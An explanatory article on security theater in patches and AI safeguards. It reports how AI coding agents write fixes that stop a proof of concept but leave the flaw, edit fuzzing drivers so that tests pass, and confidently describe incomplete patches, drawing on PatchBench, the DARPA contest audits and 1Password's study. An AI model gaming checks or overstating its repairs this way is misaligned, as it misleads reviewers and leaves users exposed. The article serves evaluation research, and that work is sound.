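# Security theater in AI safety patches and how reviewers detect it

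## What makes a safety measure security theater?

Security theater is a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them. Bruce Schneier, an American security writer, coined the term in a 2003 book and has applied it mostly to airports and counterterrorism. The term also fits some software patches and AI safeguards. A patch here is a proposed change to software that should remove a flaw attackers could use. A safeguard is a measure on or around an AI model that should prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

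Cisco's first fix for a flaw in the RV320, a router it sold to small offices, is an example of security theater. RedTeam Pentesting's *Cisco RV320 Unauthenticated Configuration Export* reports that in September 2018 the German firm's testers found that anyone who could reach the router's web page could download its settings without logging in. The settings included password hashes, and a hash alone was enough to log in. The firmware Cisco released in January 2019 blocked curl, a common command-line tool for fetching web pages, which it recognized by the name curl attaches to each request. The testers changed the name to "kurl", sent the request as a POST instead of a GET (two standard types of web request), and received the settings as before. Someone who checked the router with an ordinary curl command would have seen it fail and could easily have concluded that the hole was closed. In late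 March, Help Net Security's *Cisco botched patches for its RV320/RV325 routers* (2019) reported more than 8,000 exposed routers. In its advisory, Cisco (2019) acknowledged that the first fix was incomplete and, on April 4, announced a complete one.

### Feeling safe and being safe

*Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines security theater by its effect, as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. One example is the guard who checks photo ID in an office lobby, although nobody has explained how having a photo ID makes a visitor less dangerous. Another is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after September 11, 2001, with no bullets in their guns. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) had earlier defined it by its purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure".

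Neither advisory contains evidence that Cisco designed the January router firmware to reassure its customers, so the firmware was not theater by the 2007 definition, but it nearly was by the definition based on effect. Blocking curl stopped some careless scanning, which is why "without making them much safer" is a better test than "without doing anything". The definition based on effect is also more practical for patches and safeguards, because a reviewer can test what a change does but can rarely test why its author made it.

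People can feel safer than they are for a long time if nobody can notice the difference. Schneier (2008) wrote in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that people notice when they have enough good and bad outcomes to draw a conclusion from and not too much emotion. A town that buys burglar alarms can watch its burglary rate, but a country that buys an antiterrorism system and had no attacks before or since has learned nothing about whether the system works. Patches are more like the antiterrorism system, because attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of published flaws, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck that Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs*. Most owners who install a patch would therefore have had no trouble that year without it.

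Schneier thinks some security theater is useful. The 2007 essay begins in a maternity ward where every baby wore a radio tag that set off an alarm at the door. Abductors had taken about 233 infants in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000 births, while infant mortality was one in 145. The tags could prevent very little, but they let parents relax when a doctor took the baby away for a test. After some famous poisonings in the 1980s, tamper-resistant seals on medicines similarly brought an exaggerated fear closer to the actual risk, even though a syringe can go through a seal. For the same reason, Schneier judged that the troops with empty guns were probably right for a public that had become afraid to fly. Still, he calls most theater a bad trade in the 2007 essay, and he adds in the 2009 essay that it uses up resources that could do more good elsewhere.

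This defense depends on the danger staying small. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of a talk, records an objection from the audience that if the threat gets worse, people will still feel safe and underestimate it. The defense also requires that the comfort not lead people to drop other precautions. The baby tags do well on this second condition, since Schneier mentions no sign that they replaced the hospital education programs, which were mostly responsible for the earlier fall in abductions.

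The router patch does badly when fear is compared with danger, because the hole was real and code for exploiting it was public within days of the January announcement. Owners could also have easily taken the settings page off the open internet by switching off remote management. Cisco added that recommendation to its advisory only on March 28, the day after RedTeam Pentesting published its second finding. For two months, owners who had installed the update had no obvious reason to turn remote management off, so reassurance displaced a real measure. Most security patches carry the same risk, because they respond to actual flaws and there is rarely an exaggerated fear to correct. The comparison is harder to make for AI models. Schneier could make it because there are counts of infant abductions, but few harms from a new model have been counted that way.

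### A code patch and a model safeguard

Many code patches are only a few lines long. FreeType, a font-drawing library that Chrome uses, reserved too little memory for certain images inside fonts and wrote past the end of that memory. After a report in 2014, its developers added a check that rejects any image more than 32,767 pixels high or wide. In 2020, they had to move the check to an earlier line because attackers had found another way to cause an overflow in the same function (Stone, 2021, *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*).

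A typical safeguard is an output filter, a second program that reads a chatbot's draft answer and withholds it if it appears to contain, for example, instructions for making a poison. Companies also present their testing as a safety measure. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its failures, and concluded that presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to security theater. They acknowledged that companies may use it well in private. A related charge is safetywashing, which means presenting general capability gains, or measures with little effect, as progress in safety.

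In practice, the two kinds of change differ in how closely outsiders can inspect them. Anyone can read a patch to an open-source program line by line, but outsiders can usually only send a model questions and read its answers.

### How a patch reaches users

On GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, a patch arrives as a pull request, which is a request to merge a set of changes into the project. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the stages. The author makes the changes in a separate copy or branch of the project and opens the request. Automated checks then build the program, run its tests and scan the code, while reviewers comment on the changed lines and the author revises them. Once the patch has passed the required reviews and checks, a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes enter the project, can merge it into the main code.

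Linux developers do this by email, with more layers. According to *How the development process works* in the Linux kernel documentation, an author posts a patch to a mailing list, other developers criticize it, and the maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel decides whether to accept it. Accepted patches then go into shared test versions and finally to Linus Torvalds, the only person who can merge them into the main kernel. Torvalds directly picked 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in one release. The rest reached him through a "chain of trust", in which each maintainer relies on the judgment of those below. The shared test versions bring further review and expose conflicts between patches, but a patch can leave a flaw in place without conflicting with any other. Most maintainers also have day jobs, so they have little time for review even without AI slop, meaning AI-generated submissions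 that take more effort to review than they are worth.

A security patch often cites a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog of flaws. The router's flaw was listed as CVE-2019-1653. According to IBM's *What is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)?*, each number consists of the CVE prefix, the year of assignment and a serial number. Organizations authorized by the CVE Program assign the numbers, and the assigning organization is often the product's maker. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a flaw should get a number whether or not a fix exists, and the fix itself should not get one. If a fix turns out to be incomplete, the assigning organization may keep the old number or issue a new one.

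After a failed patch, a flaw may keep its CVE number or get a new one. The router flaw kept its number through two rounds of patching. Stone reported that the original demonstration of CVE-2019-1367, a flaw in Internet Explorer, still worked after Microsoft patched it, and Microsoft released the second patch under a new number, CVE-2019-1429. A CVE number in a patch description identifies the flaw the author meant to fix, but it isn't evidence that the patch fixed it.

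*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total passed that mark in November. Cornelißen gives 48,150 for all of 2025 and quotes a VulnCheck researcher who attributes most of the current flow to AI-assisted searching. Attackers have these tools too, and Google's threat analysts found that hackers are getting better at using AI to scan patches and exploit the bugs behind them (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). A patch that fixes nothing may therefore be worse than no patch, since it can show attackers where to look while the owners believe the problem is solved.

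### Does it work, and has anyone shown it?

The basic evidence of a code flaw is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers the flaw and so shows that it is real. A reviewer can run the PoC before and after the patch. If the PoC no longer triggers the flaw and the project's other tests still succeed, the patch is plausible, which means only that it passes these automatic checks. A correct patch removes the flaw itself and keeps the program's intended behavior.

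A software patch can pass its tests without fixing the bug. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the results of GenProg, an early program that repaired software by trying edits until the tests passed. Its developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2. For 37 of the 55, no patch gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. These patches had passed because some tests checked only that the program ended without an error code. Of the 110 patches that did give the right output on the test inputs, 104 amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality.

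The same pair of questions applies to safeguards. Does the change reduce the risk it names, and has anyone shown that it does?

| | Someone has tested it well enough to tell | Nobody has |
|---|---|---|
| **It reduces the risk** | Substantive, with evidence | Unproven, though it works |
| **It leaves the risk about as it was** | Cosmetic, and exposed as such | Unproven, and in fact cosmetic |

A cosmetic change alters what people see or measure but leaves the danger roughly the same. It becomes theater when people rely on it. An unproven change may work, but outsiders can't tell whether it does, so it would be careless to call all such changes either fake or fixed. Companies' private red-teaming is unproven until they publish enough for others to judge it. As far as its customers could tell, Cisco's January firmware was also unproven until the kurl request showed that it was cosmetic.

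A test moves a change out of the right-hand column only if a cosmetic change would fail it. A cosmetic change to the router could pass a test that used an ordinary curl request, and a cosmetic GenProg patch could pass a check for error codes.

### Why intent does not settle it

Neither question in the grid concerns the author's intent, because a patch can pass its tests without working even when nobody meant to deceive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes what happened when MIT Lincoln Labs gave a faulty sorting program to GenProg, a search procedure that keeps whatever scores well. The tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. GenProg had no intentions of any kind. The people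 who reported its 55 fixes were not lying either, since Qi and colleagues trace most of the false successes to errors in the software that checked the patches.

Experienced human engineers also produce incomplete patches under ordinary pressures. Stone, of Google's Project Zero team, examined the 24 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them) that defenders caught in use in 2020. Six were closely related to publicly known flaws, and some of the attacks differed from earlier ones by only a line or two of code. Stone writes that vendors often block only the attack path shown in the proof of concept, and also faults researchers who report a bug but never look at how the patch works.

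AI agents now do this too. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *PatchBench* that agents frequently change the code where a program crashes but leave the mistake that caused the crash. They attribute this to checking patches with a single proof of concept (PoC), which rewards such changes. An agent can produce such a patch and describe it confidently without intending to mislead the reviewer.

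Motive is also hard to infer from the record. RedTeam Pentesting notes that on March 25, 2019, Cisco asked it to postpone publishing the second router finding, and that it declined. Cisco may have wanted to hide an embarrassment, or it may have wanted its complete fix, which came ten days later, to reach customers before the attack did. In either case, the firmware that customers were running still disclosed its settings in response to a request with the user agent "kurl".

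## How can a patch stop the reported failure and leave the flaw?

Programs often fail far from the mistake that caused the failure. That mistake, the root cause, can keep producing bad data after a patch has stopped the reported failure. An AI agent wrote such a patch for CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small interpreter for the Ruby programming language. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry on the flaw, gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10 and warns that attackers might be able to use it to run their own code.

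### One wrong constant in mruby

mruby runs a Ruby program in two stages. A compiler translates the program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and a virtual machine then carries out the instructions. The two have to agree on how to hand over the arguments of a function call. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a slot that the virtual machine can read. If there are 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine looks at the number of arguments to decide whether to expect an array.

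They differed on one kind of statement. A Ruby programmer can replace part of a string by writing a position in brackets after the string, then an equals sign and the new text. mruby treats this as a function call. The values in the brackets are its positional arguments, any keyword arguments take up one more slot, and the new text takes up another. With keyword arguments, 13 positional arguments therefore fill 15 slots, so the compiler has to start packing at 13. Shen and colleagues traced the flaw to the compiler function gen_assignment, which calculated the limit of 13 correctly but compared the count with 14 when deciding whether to pack. It therefore left the arguments unpacked in their registers when there were exactly 13 positional arguments and a keyword argument.

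Wong (2022), in *Out-of-bounds Read in mrb_get_args*, reported the flaw with a one-line program that assigns to a string, with 13 zeros and an empty set of keyword arguments in the brackets. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments and treated the value in the first register as an array. That value was a plain number, so mruby tried to read the array's contents from memory address 0x11, where programs keep no data, and crashed.

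The crash report came from AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses and prints a crash trace, a list of the functions that were still running at that moment. The trace in Wong's report lists eight mruby functions. The top one, mrb_get_args, reads arguments for the virtual machine. gen_assignment is missing because it had finished before the virtual machine started, so someone who read only the trace would not have learned which line needed repair.

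mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. On GitHub's *codegen.c* commit page, they explain that it must pack at 13 too because two extra arguments are still to come. With that change, every function that reads arguments gets the array it expects.

The AI agent left the compiler unchanged and added a check in the virtual machine, just before the read that had crashed. With the check, mruby unpacks the first register only if it holds an array. Wong's program no longer crashes, which makes the patch plausible. But the agent did not add the check to the virtual machine's other routines that read arguments. A similar assignment to part of an array, instead of part of a string, still reads memory out of bounds.

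The check is also inadequate where it does apply. If the first of the 13 arguments is an array of two numbers, the check passes and the virtual machine unpacks those two numbers as if they were the whole argument list. mruby then computes an answer from the wrong arguments and reports no error. This is harder to notice than a crash, and a reviewer who replays the original program won't see it.

### A short catalog of cosmetic fixes

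The mruby patch adds a guard at the point of failure. Shen and colleagues found that this was the most common pattern among patches that stopped the original PoC but failed stricter tests. It accounted for 41 of 81 such patches from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 47 of 87 from Anthropic's Claude Code. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged an array just before the line that overflowed it. The malformed values that caused the overflow could still reach other arrays.

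In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, based at Georgia Tech, reviewed 630 patches by hand and found 145 that were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check, including the project's own tests. The team classified 38 of those 145 as treating the symptom. For example, some agents had enlarged a buffer when the real mistake was an off-by-one calculation.

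Other patches block one way of exploiting a flaw but not the rest. Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java, let user input reach an evaluator that can run text as code. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that both models in its study often escaped certain characters in the input, which stops the known attack string. A correct fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as resolving their flaws had this kind of weakness, so even a patch judged successful may stop only the attacks that the reviewers knew about.

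A guard can also be in the right place but too weak. Team Atlanta gives the example of a limit on memory requests set so high that huge requests still got through. In a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, the flaw was that the code relied on a length that the sender of a packet can set to anything. Many agents' patches relied on the same length.

Some patches change the test instead of the vulnerable program. Fuzzing tools look for flaws by using a small driver program to feed a library many odd inputs. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) shows a patch for an overflow in a video decoder in which the AI tool changed how much memory the driver set aside. The PoC stopped failing, but any application that used the decoder still had the flaw.

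A human-written commit to Skia, a graphics library, had the same effect. ARVO, a collection of past flaws and their fixes, lists the commit as the fix for an overflow. But Shen and colleagues found that it only changed how the fuzzing driver interprets its input, so the old PoC no longer triggered the overflow. Skia's developers may never have intended the commit as a fix, since Shen and colleagues attribute that label to ARVO.

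Removing the affected feature, by contrast, usually does remove the flaw. An agent named Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, a library that classifies network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracts metadata from TLS connections. That patch isn't strictly cosmetic, but it isn't correct either, because users lose something the library is supposed to do. Reviewers still can't reject every deletion. If a program releases the same memory twice, deleting the second release may be the right repair.

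A patch may also drop bad input silently, or change what the program does with good input. Changed or broken behavior was the most frequent problem in Team Atlanta's review, with 55 cases. Several agents correctly added a check for a missing value but also made the function return early, which skipped the work that should have followed. In Assimp, a library for importing 3D models, Claude Code prevented an overflow by rewriting a loop, but the rewrite changed the number of faces in the imported model. Shen and colleagues also saw checks that rejected valid input, but less often, because agents tend to write checks that are too narrow.

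Finally, a patch can introduce a new flaw. Team Atlanta mentions patches that doubled a memory allocation to prevent an overflow, after which the program silently read garbage from the extra space. Shen and colleagues found that this kind of damage is uncommon. On average, the agents they tested passed a check for new memory errors on ordinary inputs in 95.7 percent of tasks. That check can't detect other kinds of new flaws, such as a login bypass.

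### How many plausible patches survive an audit?

Zheng and colleagues ran three repair tools on 101 real flaws in which a program reads or writes outside a block of memory. PatchAgent and San2Patch let a language model change any code. CodeMechanic, which the researchers built, only allows a check immediately before the dangerous access. The check ends the program if the address is outside the block. All three tools used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from mid-2025, and had five attempts at each flaw. A patch only had to stop the PoC to count as plausible here. The researchers compared every plausible patch by hand with the developers' fix.

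| Result of the audit | CodeMechanic | PatchAgent | San2Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible patches | 51 | 36 | 45 |
| Equivalent to the developers' fix | 17 | 5 | 4 |
| Blocks the reported access but does less than the developers' fix | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| Breaks intended behavior | 17 | 13 | 28 |

The "equivalent" row includes patches that add harmless extra checks, which make up 11 of CodeMechanic's 17 patches in that row. The row below includes patches that stop the bad access but may silently mishandle malformed input. PatchAgent wrote four of these and San2Patch wrote six.

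Zheng and colleagues call a patch correct unless it breaks intended behavior, which gives totals of 34, 23 and 17. Counting only patches that match the developers' fix leaves 26 of the 132 plausible ones. San2Patch produced more plausible patches than PatchAgent but fewer correct ones on either count. The exact numbers matter less than the gap between how many patches pass the PoC and how many pass the audit, because newer models would probably do better and the researchers were evaluating their own tool against its rivals.

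CodeMechanic is an awkward case for the catalog because every patch it writes is a guard at the point of failure. The paper defends these guards as a temporary measure that a permanent repair must follow. It argues that while developers look for the root cause, it is better for an attack to shut the program down than to take it over. The guard stops the program, whereas the mruby patch let it continue with the wrong arguments. A guard labeled as temporary is an honest stopgap, but it would become security theater if the project closed the bug report and never made the permanent repair.

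Some of these guards were bad even as stopgaps. One required the character at position *i* of a string to lie before position *i*, which is impossible, so the program would quit on valid input. In another, the model copied a memory address from its debugging session into the check. Such addresses can change from one run to the next, so the guard could pass the PoC test and still leave the flaw exploitable.

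### Why AI agents drift toward the crash site

An agent usually begins with the crash report, which describes the symptom. Shen and colleagues measured how closely patches follow the report by running Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an older set of 300 repair tasks. SEC-bench accepts any patch that stops the PoC. They found that 81 percent of the patches changed a function in the crash trace. This alone proves little, because the mistake is often in one of those functions.

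In the 92 tasks where the developers had made their repair outside the trace, 64 percent of the agent's patches still changed a function in the trace and passed. Some of these patches may be sound, since a flaw can have more than one good repair and a patch can change several functions. But the trace is unlikely to contain a second good place for the repair that often. Shen and colleagues built their own benchmark, PatchBench, only from flaws whose repair lies outside the trace.

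The crash site is also much easier to find than the cause. CodeMechanic has to identify the out-of-bounds pointer, then the limits of the memory block it should have stayed in. Zheng and colleagues report that it found the pointer for 78 of the 101 flaws but the limits for only 45 of those, mainly because programs usually define the block far from the line that crashes.

Agents also get little feedback that would push them to read more code or try more inputs. The instructions in PatchBench explicitly tell the agent to fix the root cause, but they describe a valid fix as one that makes the errors in the PoC replay go away. They give the agent one command to compile the program and another to run that replay. The replay doesn't distinguish a repair of mruby's compiler from a guard in its virtual machine.

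Team Atlanta's agents faced a stricter check because their patches also had to pass the project's existing tests. If a patch failed, the agent received the error output and could try again, up to three attempts in all. A cosmetic patch that passed produced no error output, so the agent had no sign that the patch needed more work.

The feedback can't be the whole explanation, because language models wrote such patches before they could run tests on their own work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which models given no examples often added a check for a missing value and left the deeper flaw in place. People seem to take the same shortcut, since Stone reports that software vendors often block only the attack in the PoC.

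1Password gave models accurate guidance about what caused the flaw and how to fix it in some prompts, and wrong guidance in others. Accurate guidance led to about twice as many clean fixes as wrong guidance, but most of the patches still left the flaw open, added a new one or changed the program's behavior.

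## How often do AI-written security patches fail?

Published failure rates for AI-written security patches differ widely. One 2026 audit found that as few as 16 percent of a system's patches were wrong, while another study from the same year implies 74 percent. Much of the difference comes from which flaws the researchers chose and what they counted as a failure. The strictest test used hard memory flaws in C and C++. The best agent stopped the reported crash in 97 percent of tasks but properly repaired the flaw in only 59 percent.

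### PatchBench: hard flaws in disguised code

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench after Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 percent of SEC-bench tasks. SEC-bench tested each patch only against the proof-of-concept exploit, so the score did not show how many patches were cosmetic. The model might also have reproduced developers' published fixes from its training data.

To estimate how often that happened, the researchers scored how closely each patch resembled the developers' fix:

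DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU + 0.3 × BLEU_w + 0.2 × Match_ast + 0.2 × Match_df

BLEU measures how many short runs of code symbols the two patches share, and BLEU_w does the same but gives more weight to programming keywords. Match_ast compares the grammatical structure of the surrounding code, and Match_df compares how values pass from one line to another. The researchers treated a patch as memorized if it scored above 0.75. This threshold gave no false positives on 100 tasks they had labeled by hand.

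By this measure, 22.0 percent of the SEC-bench patches from Codex were memorized, as were 27.7 percent of those from Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. When the same models saw only the flawed code and could not explore the project, the shares were 8.3 and 10.7 percent. Shen and colleagues suspect that more context helps a model recall the old fix. But there are few sensible ways to add a missing bounds check, so an agent that has read the whole project may also arrive at the developers' version independently. The researchers acknowledge that they can't trace any patch to a model's training data.

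PatchBench moves old flaws into newer code so that the old fixes no longer work. The researchers reversed each developer fix to create a change that restores the flaw, and found the newest version of the project in which that change still applied and the PoC still caused the crash. They then renamed variables, restructured loops and swapped blocks of code around the flaw so that the original fix no longer fitted. They also wrote a reference patch by hand for each task and dropped tasks whose original fix had not removed the root cause. The agents had no web access.

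After these changes, none of Codex's patches and only 1.4 percent of Claude Code's scored above 0.75. The disguise may not be the only reason for the low scores. About 40 percent of the patches scored zero because they changed entirely different parts of the program from the reference patch, which suggests that the agents often didn't find the right place.

Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where the repair site was hard to find. The repair had to be outside the crash trace, and the functions in progress at the two sites could not overlap too much. Specifically, they required |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| to be at most one half, where A is the set of functions in progress when the program first reaches the repair site and B is the set in progress at the crash. This left 213 tasks from 32 projects.

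A patch solved a task only if the program no longer crashed on any of the related inputs that the researchers had found in 20 minutes of fuzzing, typically a few dozen. The patched program also had to pass the project's own tests and produce the same output on ordinary inputs as it did with the reference patch. The table shows eight of the 11 agents. OpenHands is an open-source program that can run models from different companies, and Atlantis and RoboDuck are repair systems from a 2025 competition. The last column is calculated from the first and third.

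| Agent and model | Stops the original PoC (%) | Stops related PoCs too (%) | Solves the task (%) | Wrong among patches that stop the original PoC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 | 39 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 58.2 | 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 | 42 |
| Atlantis, both of these models | 92.0 | 70.9 | 48.4 | 47 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 44.1 | 43 |
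| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 56 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 48.8 | 31.5 | 45 |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5 | 39.9 | 29.6 | 36 |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1 percent of patches stopped the original PoC and 45.3 percent solved the task. Every agent failed on the same 67 tasks, or 31 percent of the total. When the researchers raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex improved only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent, and it had already reached 61.5 percent at $15.

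The last column matters most for security theater, because a patch that fails on the original PoC won't fool anyone who runs it. RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks but had the lowest share of wrong patches among those that looked right. Its software lets the model end a run when it isn't confident enough, which may be part of the reason. When an agent gives up, the flaw stays open, but people are unlikely to think it was fixed.

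In the same software, the older GPT-5 stopped 96.2 percent of PoCs and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 98.1 percent, but GPT-5 solved only 42.3 percent of tasks, compared with 58.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models had become much better at repair, and a test with a single PoC would have hidden almost all of that improvement. These figures describe models from mid-2026 and earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, which probably do better.

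If anything, the grading was slightly lenient. Shen and colleagues manually reviewed the Codex patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1 percent still left part of the root cause in place. Subtracting those would lower Codex's success rate to about 55 percent. They also checked whether any of the 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of outputs had been wrongly rejected, and found that all 18 were wrong.

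PatchBench's tasks are harder than a typical repair, since fewer than a third of the flaws in SEC-bench had their repair outside the crash trace. An agent's success rate on all memory flaws should therefore be higher than its PatchBench score, though these data don't show how much higher. The work received gifts from OpenAI and grants from the US National Science Foundation and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. An OpenAI model came first, but the overall result does not reflect well on it.

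### Wrong patches in DARPA's contest

The 2025 competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, organized by the US defense research agency DARPA to develop systems that find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the final, in which seven teams' systems worked on their own for about 143 hours. The scored part contained 63 planted flaws in C and Java projects. The organizers wrote most of them by hand, so the models could not have seen the fixes.

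A patch earned three to six points and a PoC only one or two, because a working patch saves developers more effort. The organizers tested each patch against the PoCs from all the teams, so a patch that blocked only one attack was less likely to pass. However, a team that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost only about 6 percent of its points there.

For the study, at least two security experts checked the label on each patch. Shen and colleagues cite its finding that 16 to 38 percent of patches from Claude Code and Atlantis, the Team Atlanta system that won the contest, were wrong even though they had passed all the automatic checks. Team Atlanta's later manual review found that 23 percent of the patches were wrong, which is within that range. The two audits are not independent, since seven people worked on both. These people were also partly judging their own system, which gave them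 a reason to be lenient, so the rates are unlikely to be exaggerated.

These rates are mostly lower than the 39 to 56 percent for most agents in the PatchBench table. That makes sense, because the contest patches had already passed tests that PatchBench runs only after a patch has stopped the original PoC. The contest also did not require flaws to be far from the crash.

The contest systems already lag behind Codex when they use the same model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex solved 59.2 percent of the PatchBench tasks, while Trail of Bits' Buttercup solved 42.7 percent and RoboDuck 29.6 percent. Shen and colleagues blame the software around the model, much of which was written when models needed closer guidance. In 23.5 percent of the tasks, Buttercup wrote no patch because its search component didn't find the relevant code.

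### The FLAWED study

A much gloomier figure came from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects". 1Password, which sells a password manager, used the paper to launch its research group, Off-by-1 Labs, in August 2026. A security company gains attention when its research group's first paper is striking.

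The researchers chose six serious flaws in open-source software, one each in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. All six became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each official fix had to change several files, functions or code paths.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per flaw, 20 for each combination of nine prompts and three ways of working. The prompts gave advice of varying quality. The model either had to write the patch in a single attempt, could revise it after a check, or could explore freely. Of the 6,480 patches across all flaws, the researchers excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080.

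The same two models then graded the patches, each in a fresh session and with the official fix as a guide. The published rates are the average of their verdicts. 1Password reports these results:

- 26.0 percent of the patches were clean fixes.
- 20.1 percent fixed the flaw but wrongly changed something else in the program.
- 53.9 percent left the flaw open, added a new one or did both.

Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated repair is currently more likely to alter a program, add flaws or hide them than to fix known ones. They also argued that generating many patches saves no work if most are bad, because judging whether a complex patch is complete often requires a reviewer to understand the code well enough to have written the patch. Wheeler repeats this argument in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for the Open Source Security Foundation. Bressers (2026),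 in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, a podcast episode with one of the researchers, called the paper "a breath of fresh air" for its scientific approach.

The paper also includes a case study of two patches from Patch the Planet, a joint project of OpenAI and the security consulting firm Trail of Bits to fix open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests in the project's first week. The case study examines a memory flaw in freenginx, a web server. freenginx can store a piece of Perl code, called a callback, to run later, but Perl sometimes destroyed the callback before freenginx used it.

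An agent directed by a Trail of Bits engineer wrote the patch. The patch kept the callback alive but left one of three vulnerable paths open. It also introduced a crash when a request timed out, because freenginx made the request unusable before releasing the callback, and that release could run Perl code that still needed the request. Trail of Bits accepts this criticism. It adds that the freenginx maintainer closed the pull request and wrote a fix that covered all three paths but caused the same crash.

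### The case against the 26 percent

In September, Trail of Bits replied with a post titled *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. The firm had a stake in the argument because the paper had criticized its patch, and because the firm sells security reviews and works with OpenAI, whose model was one of the two tested. The objections are still easy to check, since 1Password published all the patches and its software.

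Trail of Bits mainly objects to the conditions under which the models worked. Two of the nine prompts, which account for 22 percent of the data, told the agent to apply a wrong fix. In 36 percent of the trials, including some that used those prompts, the agent couldn't build or run the program. GPT-5.5 ran at its default medium reasoning effort and Opus 4.8 at its default high effort, though both had higher settings. The choice of flaws also mattered, since clean-fix rates ranged from 3 percent for one flaw to 60 percent for another. A different set of six could have produced a very different average.

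The wrong advice explains only part of the low score. 1Password reports 31 percent clean fixes when all the guidance was correct, five points above the overall figure. Davi Ottenheimer, another critic, quotes a figure of 65.0 percent from the paper for correct guidance, but he calls it the fix rate, so it may include patches that fixed the flaw but changed other behavior. The ban on testing may be a more serious problem, since few developers would ask an agent for a security patch and then forbid it to run the program.

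In flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), Ottenheimer objected mainly to using models to grade patches written by models, because the grader could miss the same problems as the patch writer. The paper's own check supports this concern. When a model graded its own patches, it chose the same one of five categories as human reviewers in only 65.9 percent of cases. Trail of Bits points out that agreement rose to 87.7 percent on the simpler question of whether the original flaw was gone. The finding that many patches left the flaw open is therefore better supported than the exact share of clean fixes.

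Some grading errors made the models look better than they were. The official Linux fix used as the answer key contained an error, which the kernel developers corrected in the next commit. The researchers found that 248 of the models' Linux patches repeated this error, and the graders had caught only 24 of them. If the graders had counted the other 224 as clean, removing them would lower the overall rate of clean patches from 26.0 to about 22 percent. The graders also marked many Chrome patches as clean when they had only moved the flaw into a callback.

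Other errors went the opposite way, and Trail of Bits found that 8 percent of the verdicts on ActiveMQ patches had penalized a behavior change that the fix was supposed to make. Because the verdicts erred in both directions and the working conditions were artificial, 26 percent is a poor estimate of how an agent performs in ordinary use. It better supports the claim that models often fail on complex flaws when they have poor information or can't test their work.

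Ottenheimer also accused 1Password of knowingly publishing false figures for profit and announced a legal complaint. His evidence is that the paper described the grading failures on later pages but kept the original numbers in its abstract. That is a fair criticism of how 1Password presented the result, but it doesn't prove intent to deceive, and researchers who wanted to hide an error would be unlikely to document it. In the same post, he attacks the company over unrelated political matters and discloses no business interest of his own.

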